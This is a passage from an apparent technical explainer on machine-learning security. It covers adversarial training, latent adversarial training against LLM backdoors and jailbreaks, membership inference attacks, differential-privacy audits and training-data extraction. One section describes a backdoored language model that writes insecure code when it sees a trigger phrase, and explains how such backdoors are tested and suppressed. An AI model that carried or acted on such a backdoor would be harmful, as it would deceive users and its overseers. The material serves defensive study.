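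| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The two networks with no robustness are among the most accurate on unaltered images. They also do well against FGSM, sometimes better than on unaltered images, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would think the training had succeeded. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it happens suddenly, often within a single pass through the data.

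In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network against FGSM changes of different sizes. It did well at 6/255 but much worse at 2/255, even though an attacker allowed changes of up to 6/255 could also make the smaller one. The network had learned to give the right answer at the distance where its training examples always lay, but its decision boundary curved in between the original image and the altered one. In the earlier one-feature model with score 20(x − 0.5)² − 0.1, FGSM also jumps over the inputs that would mislead the model.

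A random start makes this collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it didn't prevent the collapse when larger changes to the inputs were allowed. That paper argues that random starts help by making the average change smaller, because the network is closer to linear over short distances. It disputes the explanation that they help by making the training examples more varied.

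The simplest safeguard is to run PGD on a few batches after every pass through the data. Teymourian and colleagues found an earlier sign by comparing the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the altered image, both of which training already computes. One step is a good attack while the two gradients point in similar directions. In one run, the gradients' similarity began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their training method, SORA, uses similar information to shorten the attack's step when the network curves too much.

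Fixes that work on one dataset may fail on another. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, two earlier one-step methods reached a robust accuracy of only 1.9%, compared with 35.5% for SORA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same two methods came within about three points of SORA. Teymourian and colleagues found no settings for the earlier methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and ordinary photographs. A fast method with good results on CIFAR-10 may therefore not work on the X-ray company's chest images.

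### Changes outside the budget

Even successful training protects mainly against the kind of change it used. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which had a faint geometric pattern laid over them. This made the networks more robust to patterns in new shapes but not to patterns in new colours. Six volunteers shown such patterns identified more than 93% of the pictures in a ten-class test, even when the pattern was much stronger.

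The X-ray company could add cropped and contrast-adjusted images to the training loop, but it would have to think of each kind of change first.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the example with two training points, the robust model had a smaller ordinary margin but still classified both points correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in some simple settings, making a model robust has to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

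In an invented example, one feature matches the true class, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Another 100 features each average 0.2 in the direction of the true class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages 20 in that direction with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.4 can turn the average of 0.2 into −0.2, and the sum's sign is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same attack can shrink the first feature from 1 to 0.6 but can't change its sign. The most accurate model therefore uses the weak features, while a robust model can't rely on them and is limited to 95% accuracy. More training data would not remove this loss of accuracy.

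Experimental results so far are consistent with the theory. Bunzel compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. Only two of the defended networks were more accurate on unaltered images, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

But part of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues is both far more robust and 6.4 points more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. A theoretical study, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), also found that more training images, or a clearer signal in them, reduced errors both with and without an attack. Its experiments confirmed this for a standard image network on digits, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. But the experiments used a budget of a twentieth of the signal's strength, whereas the budget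 in the invented case is twice the signal in each weak feature. The two results are compatible because more data can repair the loss when the budget is small compared with the features that separate the classes, but not when it is large enough to reverse them.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust networks rely on features that correspond better to what people see in an image, which may make the networks' mistakes easier to understand.

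### When adversarial examples improve ordinary accuracy

Some methods use adversarial examples to make a model more accurate on unaltered inputs. The best-known is AdvProp, from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract the average of the values passing through them and divide by their standard deviation. Adversarial images have different averages from ordinary ones, so a network that trains on both ends up with statistics that suit neither. AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. In each training step, the procedure

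1. computes adversarial images using the second set,
2. runs the ordinary images through the first set and the adversarial ones through the second, and
3. adds the two losses and updates the parameters that both kinds of image share.

The developer drops the second set after training. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points. The gains were larger on harder versions of the test: 6.5 points on images with blur, noise and similar damage, 7.0 on natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, and 4.8 on pictures with artificially changed textures. A still larger network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, more than a network that had trained on 3.5 billion additional images.

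AdvProp's gains grew with the size of the network, so a small network will probably gain less. With five attack steps, a training step takes about seven times the usual computation, because each attack step needs one pass and the ordinary and adversarial images need one each. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's results became much worse when it was limited to the computation of ordinary training, and proposes a version that needs less computation. AdvProp is meant to improve accuracy, so a model trained with it still needs a separate test of robust accuracy.

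Virtual adversarial training is useful when labels are scarce. It finds the small change to an input that most alters the model's output and penalises the difference, much like the second term of TRADES, which came later. The model's output on the unaltered input replaces the label, hence "virtual". If the X-ray company had diagnoses for only 1,000 of its 40,000 patients, it could apply the ordinary loss to those 1,000 and the penalty to all 40,000. The penalty pushes the boundary away from regions with many images, which helps if nearby images usually share a diagnosis. If the two diagnoses overlap in those regions, the penalty can push the boundary to the wrong place.

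Developers can't make a tiny change to a word, but they can slightly change the list of numbers that represents it inside a language model. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites papers, beginning in 2019, in which researchers fine-tuned language models against such changes to improve robustness or performance on new text. The changed numbers seldom correspond to a real word, but training on them can still keep the model from depending too closely on exact values in a small fine-tuning dataset.

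### What more computation can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10 to predict how robust accuracy grows with the number of parameters N and training images D. For generated images of perfect quality, they fitted the formula

loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

and found that robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. With 316 million parameters and 300 million images, the loss is 0.65 and robust accuracy about 77%. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and brings accuracy to about 82%. Even with unlimited size and data, the loss stays at 0.48, which corresponds to 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The network that reached 73.71% needed a little over 10²¹.

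To find out why the limit was below 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had misled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. In 727 cases the image no longer clearly showed its original class, and some showed a different one, so that an altered horse might look like another animal. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the result suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what an image of only 32 by 32 pixels shows.

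In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' result as the best for CIFAR-10. It also reported that doubling the training data adds about 5% to the certified accuracy of networks designed to be provably robust, so these networks also need much more data for a modest gain.

Adversarial training looks more promising for some language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained classifiers of different sizes to detect spam and measured how much adversarial training each needed before attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time, with ordinary accuracy staying within two points of its starting value. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose which fragments of text to replace. The computation required grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about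 four times as much computation. As a share of the computation used for pretraining, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Training against a weaker attack that replaced text at random didn't reach the target at any size.

Spam detection is a narrow task with a clear right answer, so these figures may not carry over to models that write text. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier research on language models, which found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did when model size was fixed. Their own results for 36 image models cover attacks with no limit on how much the image is altered, such as adding patterns or heavy damage. The attacks' success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for models ten times larger, but only 3 points lower for models trained on ten times more data. The larger models had usually been trained on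 more data too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

A developer can also use more computation each time the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this improved the robustness of models that read both images and text, provided their training had prepared them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Most of the tested models were small.

### Perturbing a model's internal activations

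A developer can carry the idea of changing a word's numbers deeper into the network. Latent adversarial training alters the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Let f be the part of the model that turns a text x into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. One version of the objective, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison with its own method, is

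min over θ of the average of [ max over v of L(g(f(x) + v), y) − L(g(f(x) + v), ỹ) ]

where y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The inner search looks for a change v that makes the harmful answer likelier and the harmless one less likely. The training step then adjusts the parameters to do the opposite. The length of v must stay below 6. The inner search takes 16 gradient steps and acts on four places in the network, and the whole procedure runs for 500 training iterations.

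Latent adversarial training is meant for faults whose triggers the developer can't find. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the phrase could be anything, searching for it is hopeless. But the phrase has to act through the model's activations, so searching for changes to those activations may trigger the behaviour without the phrase, and training can then suppress it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tested this on backdoors and on attacks that weren't used in training, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied the approach to harmful behaviours that remain after ordinary safety training. An earlier paper, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019),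 used the idea on image networks. It found that networks that had already gone through adversarial training were still easy to mislead through their inner layers, and that training those layers as well improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

Choosing a budget is harder here than for images. A radiologist can inspect an altered X-ray, but nobody can tell by inspection whether any text could produce a change of length 6 in a layer's activations. A budget that is too large trains the model on states that never occur, which may make it less useful, and one that is too small may keep the search from ever reaching the hidden behaviour.

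Early tests can overstate how well such defences work. Automated attacks may rarely succeed only because they search text poorly, and a model will tend to do well against the kind of activation changes used in its training. In a fairer test, the tester plants a backdoor in a copy of the model, a team that doesn't know the trigger applies the training, and the tester then tries the trigger. If the backdoor worked on 96 of 100 prompts before the training and works on 40 afterwards, the training has weakened the behaviour without removing it. Even if it works on none, the tester should try variations of the trigger and check whether a little further fine-tuning on harmless text brings the behaviour back.

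## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Adversarial training helps keep a model's answers correct under attack, but it doesn't hide whose records the developer used to train it. If all the records came from patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Small hospitals are especially exposed, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, because models trained on few patients often memorise more.

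Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016; conference version 2017). They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on records they were trained on from their outputs on other records. The attack needed only black-box access and worked on models trained through Google's and Amazon's cloud services. Researchers now also use such tests to check whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, and owners of a work may offer the results as evidence that a developer used it.

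### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records. Much of that improvement carries over to new records because the model learns general patterns, but some doesn't. Suppose a clerk mistakenly labelled a healthy chest X-ray "pneumonia". A model trained without that image would probably give pneumonia a low probability, while a model that trained on it many times may have memorised the wrong label.

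The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a network that was 92% accurate on new CIFAR-10 photographs. With equal numbers of members (images from the training data) and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. It should have been most reliable for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, but only 48% of those were members. Many low-loss images are so easy that a network gets them right without having trained on them. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could show only that an image was absent from the training data.

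### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, asks how a model would treat this particular record with and without having trained on it. It has four steps:

1. Train many reference models on random parts of a dataset like the target's, so that each record is in half of the training sets.
2. Take each reference model's probability p for the record's true class and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)).
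3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Compute φ for the target model and divide its likelihood under the "with" distribution by its likelihood under the "without" distribution.

The conversion in step 2 undoes the logistic function. For the two-feature model, it turns the probability 0.574 back into the score 0.3. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

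Suppose the reference models average 4 with a record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives 4.5. The logarithm of the ratio is

(4.5 − 2)²/2 − (4.5 − 4)²/2 = 3.125 − 0.125 = 3

so the observed value is e³ ≈ 20 times likelier if the record was in the training data. For an easy image, the averages might be 4.6 with it and 4.4 without. The same value of 4.5 then lies halfway between them, the ratio is 1, and the attacker learns nothing. A single loss threshold would treat the two images alike.

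A ratio of 20 means a 95% probability that the record was a member only if members and non-members were equally common to begin with. If only one in a hundred of the people the attacker might look up was in the data, the odds of membership are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can train them before choosing which record to test. In the example, if the record was not in the training data, the target's value would be 4.5 or more only 0.6% of the time. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would set the threshold at 4.33 and flag this record. If the record was in the training data, the target's value would pass that threshold 37% of the time.

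The main obstacle is the compute needed to train the reference models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10. At six minutes each, that takes about 26 hours on one machine, but the same models can then be used to test every image. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a successor, RMIA, that compares the record with many others from the same population and needs far fewer reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, note that such methods don't outperform LiRA when the attacker can train more than 128 reference models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) uses the target model's losses to estimate how well LiRA would do, which can tell an owner whether the model needs a full test.

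### Average accuracy and rare false alarms

Because average accuracy can hide the exposure of a few people, Carlini and colleagues judge attacks by the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). They compared several attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
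|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| An attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual images has the lowest average accuracy in the table but is much more dangerous than the two above it. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 27.6% of members at the same false-positive rate.

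Jebreel and Sánchez argue that such figures overstate the danger from an outsider. They trained the target networks with more of the usual measures against overfitting, which made LiRA much weaker and improved the networks' accuracy. They also had the attacker choose the threshold using only the reference models, since an outsider can't look up who was in the target's data. When members made up at most 10% of the candidates, the share of flagged records that were really members often fell sharply from nearly 100%. The set of records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a lot from one training run to the next, so an auditor can't rely on a single run to list the patients at risk. Ranking all patients by their likelihood ratios gave more stable results.

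These objections apply less to the X-ray company, which knows its own training data and can set the threshold directly. Its test measures what a very well-informed attacker could do.

### Tests that never consulted the model

Language models are too expensive for most researchers to train from scratch, so many tested membership attacks on models that others had released. They used texts that were probably in the training data as members and newer texts as non-members. Several attacks seemed to work well, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

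Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that such results are possible without using the language model being tested. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. A classifier based only on which words a page contained caught 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack, which used a language model, caught 43.2%. Das and colleagues' model-free methods beat the published attacks on all eight test sets they examined.

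Narrowing the time gap between members and non-members doesn't necessarily help. Another test set used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. GPT-4 came out that March, and its name was one of the terms that were about 25 times more common in the March papers than in the February ones. A blind test based on single words did slightly better than the best published attack, though both identified fewer than 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

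Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same flaw in six datasets that more than ten papers had used. They propose choosing at random which texts are members, for example by planting random sequences in the training data or fine-tuning a model on a random part of a collection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, get a similar effect without new training. They take a version of a model saved partway through training and compare texts used before that point with texts used later. Both groups come from the same distribution, so they differ only in whether that version had trained on them.

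A tester can check any dataset by training a simple word-based classifier to tell members from non-members without using the model. If the classifier succeeds, an attack's success on that dataset is weak evidence that the model leaks its training data.

### What strong attacks achieve on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether attacks on language models were failing for lack of reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. When they trained each model for one pass over a suitably large dataset, as is common, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Training on the same texts repeatedly raised the AUC, for example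 from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

Even then, the result for an individual text could depend on the order of the model's training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability.

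OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes better tests possible because its training data are public. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matches members and non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A word-based classifier separates them no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The best of 18 attacks reached an AUC of only 0.68 on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. The best attack that needed no labelled examples was one of the simplest. It divides the loss on a text by the text's compressed size.

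*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's official training, covering 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents that were alike in source, length and difficulty for the model, and a coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The original run included neither document, so it showed what the model would have been like without them. The table gives results for 4,832 pairs of new documents in which the chosen document was inserted once. The last column is the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the developer trained on a collection.

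| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best such attack) | 0.566 | Not reported |
| The model as it was before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run without the documents, in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

With the best possible reference, the attack still caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 8.8% after adjusting for how noisy each document's score was. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted attack would be false alarms. Training on a document made its tokens only about 2% more likely on average, which is less than the ordinary variation between documents, but the effect adds up over a collection of documents.

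However, the comparison documents have to be very similar to the ones being tested. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became about 4% more likely per token because the model had trained on other scientific papers, and this increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated text could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them, when it had only trained on other text about the same subject.

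Documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. The attack detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakens a document's effect on the model, and documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. The fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

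The most successful attack in *OLMo-Detect*, which uses the compressed size of the text, scored only 0.517 when Banaei and colleagues matched the documents by difficulty. Some of its earlier success may therefore have come from the training documents being easier, although repetition in the training data could also explain it.

### From an attack to an audit

Differential privacy limits how well any of these attacks can do. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

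P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Now let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which an attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right its false-positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

An auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, runs the attack on each, and puts the two rates into the formula. With a TPR of 0.30, an FPR of 0.01 and a negligible δ, ε is at least ln 30 ≈ 3.4, so a developer's promise of ε = 1 would seem to be false. Swapping the two datasets gives another inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which is more useful when an attack is better at recognising non-members.

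The rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 models of each kind, the attack would have flagged 300 and 10. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as unfavourable as 0.272 and 0.018, which lowers the bound on ε to 2.7. With 100 models of each kind, the attack would have flagged 30 and 1, and the bound would fall to about 1.4.

The formula also shows that a large ε guarantees little privacy. At ε = 2, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.74% of members. The US Census Bureau's ε of 19.61 would allow a true-positive rate more than 300 million times the false-positive rate.

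The standard way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary training step. It first computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The noise hides whether any one record contributed, but it also hides some of what the model should learn. Larger batches reduce this loss because the same amount of noise is spread over more records.

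### Canaries and audits from one training run

An ordinary record may affect a model too little for a good audit, so auditors add records called canaries that are easier to detect, such as a mislabeled picture for an image classifier or an unusual text for a language model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a fine-tuning procedure in which several copies of each canary replace ordinary examples, keeping the dataset the same size. The procedure uses only generated canaries whose endings have moderately low probability under a language model.

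Training hundreds of models is out of the question for a large one. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that an auditor can use many canaries in one run instead. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and gives every canary a score, such as its loss with the sign reversed. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about those in between. If δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses can't be larger, except by luck, than if each guess were right independently with probability

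e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

If ε = 1, an auditor can expect to guess correctly at most 73% of the time whether a record was in the training data. Suppose the X-ray company says that its model has ε = 1. An auditor prepares 1,000 canaries, guesses whether the 50 with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest were in the training data, and gets 90 right. If the company were correct, an auditor would get at least 90 right in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. The result implies an ε of at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence.

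Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of at most 4. With access to the parameters throughout training, they measured an ε of at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the network's accuracy by less than 5%. The gap between 1.8 and 4 could mean that the audit was too weak, that the proof was too cautious, or both. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. It gets tighter results by using the distribution of the scores. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports estimates close to the proven values on standard datasets, using about twice the usual computation.

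### An audit that found a faulty implementation

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, but the code may not implement that algorithm correctly. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested the published code for backpropagation clipping, a new training method. The method's designers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a privacy guarantee about 30 times better than earlier methods offered.

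Tramèr and colleagues made a canary by putting a checkerboard pattern in the corner of an image of a digit and giving it the wrong label. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and flagged a model if its loss on the canary was below 2.64. This flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. The claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They had chosen the canary and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded. Choosing them on the final models would have made the attack look better than it was.

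The code added too little noise. It averaged the loss over each batch, so every record's gradient was already divided by the batch size when the code limited its length. The programmers divided by the batch size again when they calculated how much noise to add, so with batches of 4,096 the noise was 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They estimated that training 1,000 models, about eight hours' work on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reduces the computation such checks need by testing each component of a privacy library separately and then combining the results into a figure for the whole program.

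If the checkerboard digit had not revealed the fault, that would not have shown the code was private. Differential privacy covers every record and every attack, so one successful attack can refute a claimed ε, but failed attacks can't prove it. A failed attack is more informative if the same attack works on an unprotected model. The X-ray company could train a second model on the same canaries without noise. If the auditor finds the canaries in that model but not in the protected one, the noise probably hid them. If the auditor finds them in neither, the attack was too weak to test anything. A patient can't conclude much from a negative result either. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA missed more than nine in ten members on CIFAR-10.

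### What differential privacy costs a language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Adding the protection only during fine-tuning would have left the much larger set of pretraining data exposed. The proven guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of text to keep the added noise small relative to the gradients.

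The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an unprotected Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

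VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training set the model back by about five years of progress. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older data and training methods of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct factual statements in each model's writing. On AI topics, the average was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma was barely ahead of GPT-2, with 39.5% against 39.1%.

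VaultGemma's developers detected no memorised text when they prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training samples, while every unprotected Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But the model's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document may fill several sequences, and the developers included some documents up to seven times. For information that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records gives an ε of up to 14, which by itself rules out very little. A secret repeated on many web pages has even less protection, because the model can learn it like any other widely published fact.

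## Recovering training data from a model

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record in question. Other attacks recover something the attacker didn't have, which may be a typical input for a class, an input that another party used in a training step, or a passage the model has memorised.

### Typical inputs, shared gradients and actual records

Model inversion produces a typical input for a class. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart took a face recognition model and a person's name, and adjusted an image's pixels until the model gave that name a high confidence score. The result was a blurred but often recognisable face, though not one of the training photographs. Inverting class 1 of the two-feature model means raising x₁ and lowering x₂ as far as possible. If both must lie between 0 and 1, the search ends at (1, 0), even if no training record was there. Inversion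 is therefore most harmful when each class is one person. Inverting the X-ray classifier would produce a generic picture of pneumonia.

The second attack applies to federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together without pooling their images. Each hospital computes the gradient on its own images and sends only that to a central server. For the two-feature model, the gradient is (p − y) · (x₁, x₂) for the two weights and p − y for the constant, where y is 1 or 0. If a hospital computes the gradient on the single record (0.6, 0.4) in class 1, it sends (−0.255, −0.170) and −0.426. The server recovers (0.6, 0.4) by dividing the first two numbers by the third, and it can tell that the record belongs to class 1 because the third number is negative.

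If the hospital adds a second record to the batch, (0.2, 0.6) in class 0, the same division gives (2.02, −0.31), which matches neither record. For neural networks, attackers search for images that would produce the gradient they received, as Zhu, Liu and Han did in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Larger batches make this harder. The hospitals can also combine their gradients so that the server receives only the sum, or add differentially private noise.

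Training data extraction recovers actual records from a trained model. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 passages from GPT-2, some containing names and contact details, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. Image models can also memorise training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption. It found near-copies of 109 of the pictures.

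### The developer's test

Developers have the training data, so they can measure memorisation directly. The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and compares its continuation with the other 50 (about 37 words). In the simplest version, the model picks the most likely token at every step, and the passage counts as extracted only if the whole continuation matches.

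Most services, however, choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many continuations. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore asks how likely the passage is to appear in n attempts. If one attempt reproduces it with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,300, this is about 90%. The simple test would probably record the same passage as safe.

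The developer can calculate p without drawing any samples, by running the model once over the passage and multiplying the probabilities of the passage's last 50 tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which still requires an average of about 87% per token.

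The simple test can miss text that a model often reproduces, as a passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, one of Meta's downloadable models, with the beginning of the passage. Choosing the most likely token at each step gave a continuation that differed slightly from the book, so the simple test failed. That continuation had a probability of 14.8%, the exact text had 14.3%, and another close variant had 6.7%. Together, these mean that the model produces the passage or something very near it at least 35.8% of the time, so six attempts are enough for a 93% chance of getting it at least once.

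Adding up the probabilities of every close variant is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens out of 50. Estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 continuations per passage. The method in the *Gatsby* study keeps only the 20 or so most likely partial continuations at each step, then adds the probabilities of those that end up close to the original. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total probability, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, the method raised the measured share of passages that OLMo 2 32B leaked from 1.42% to 2.57%.

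### Telling memorised text from predictable text

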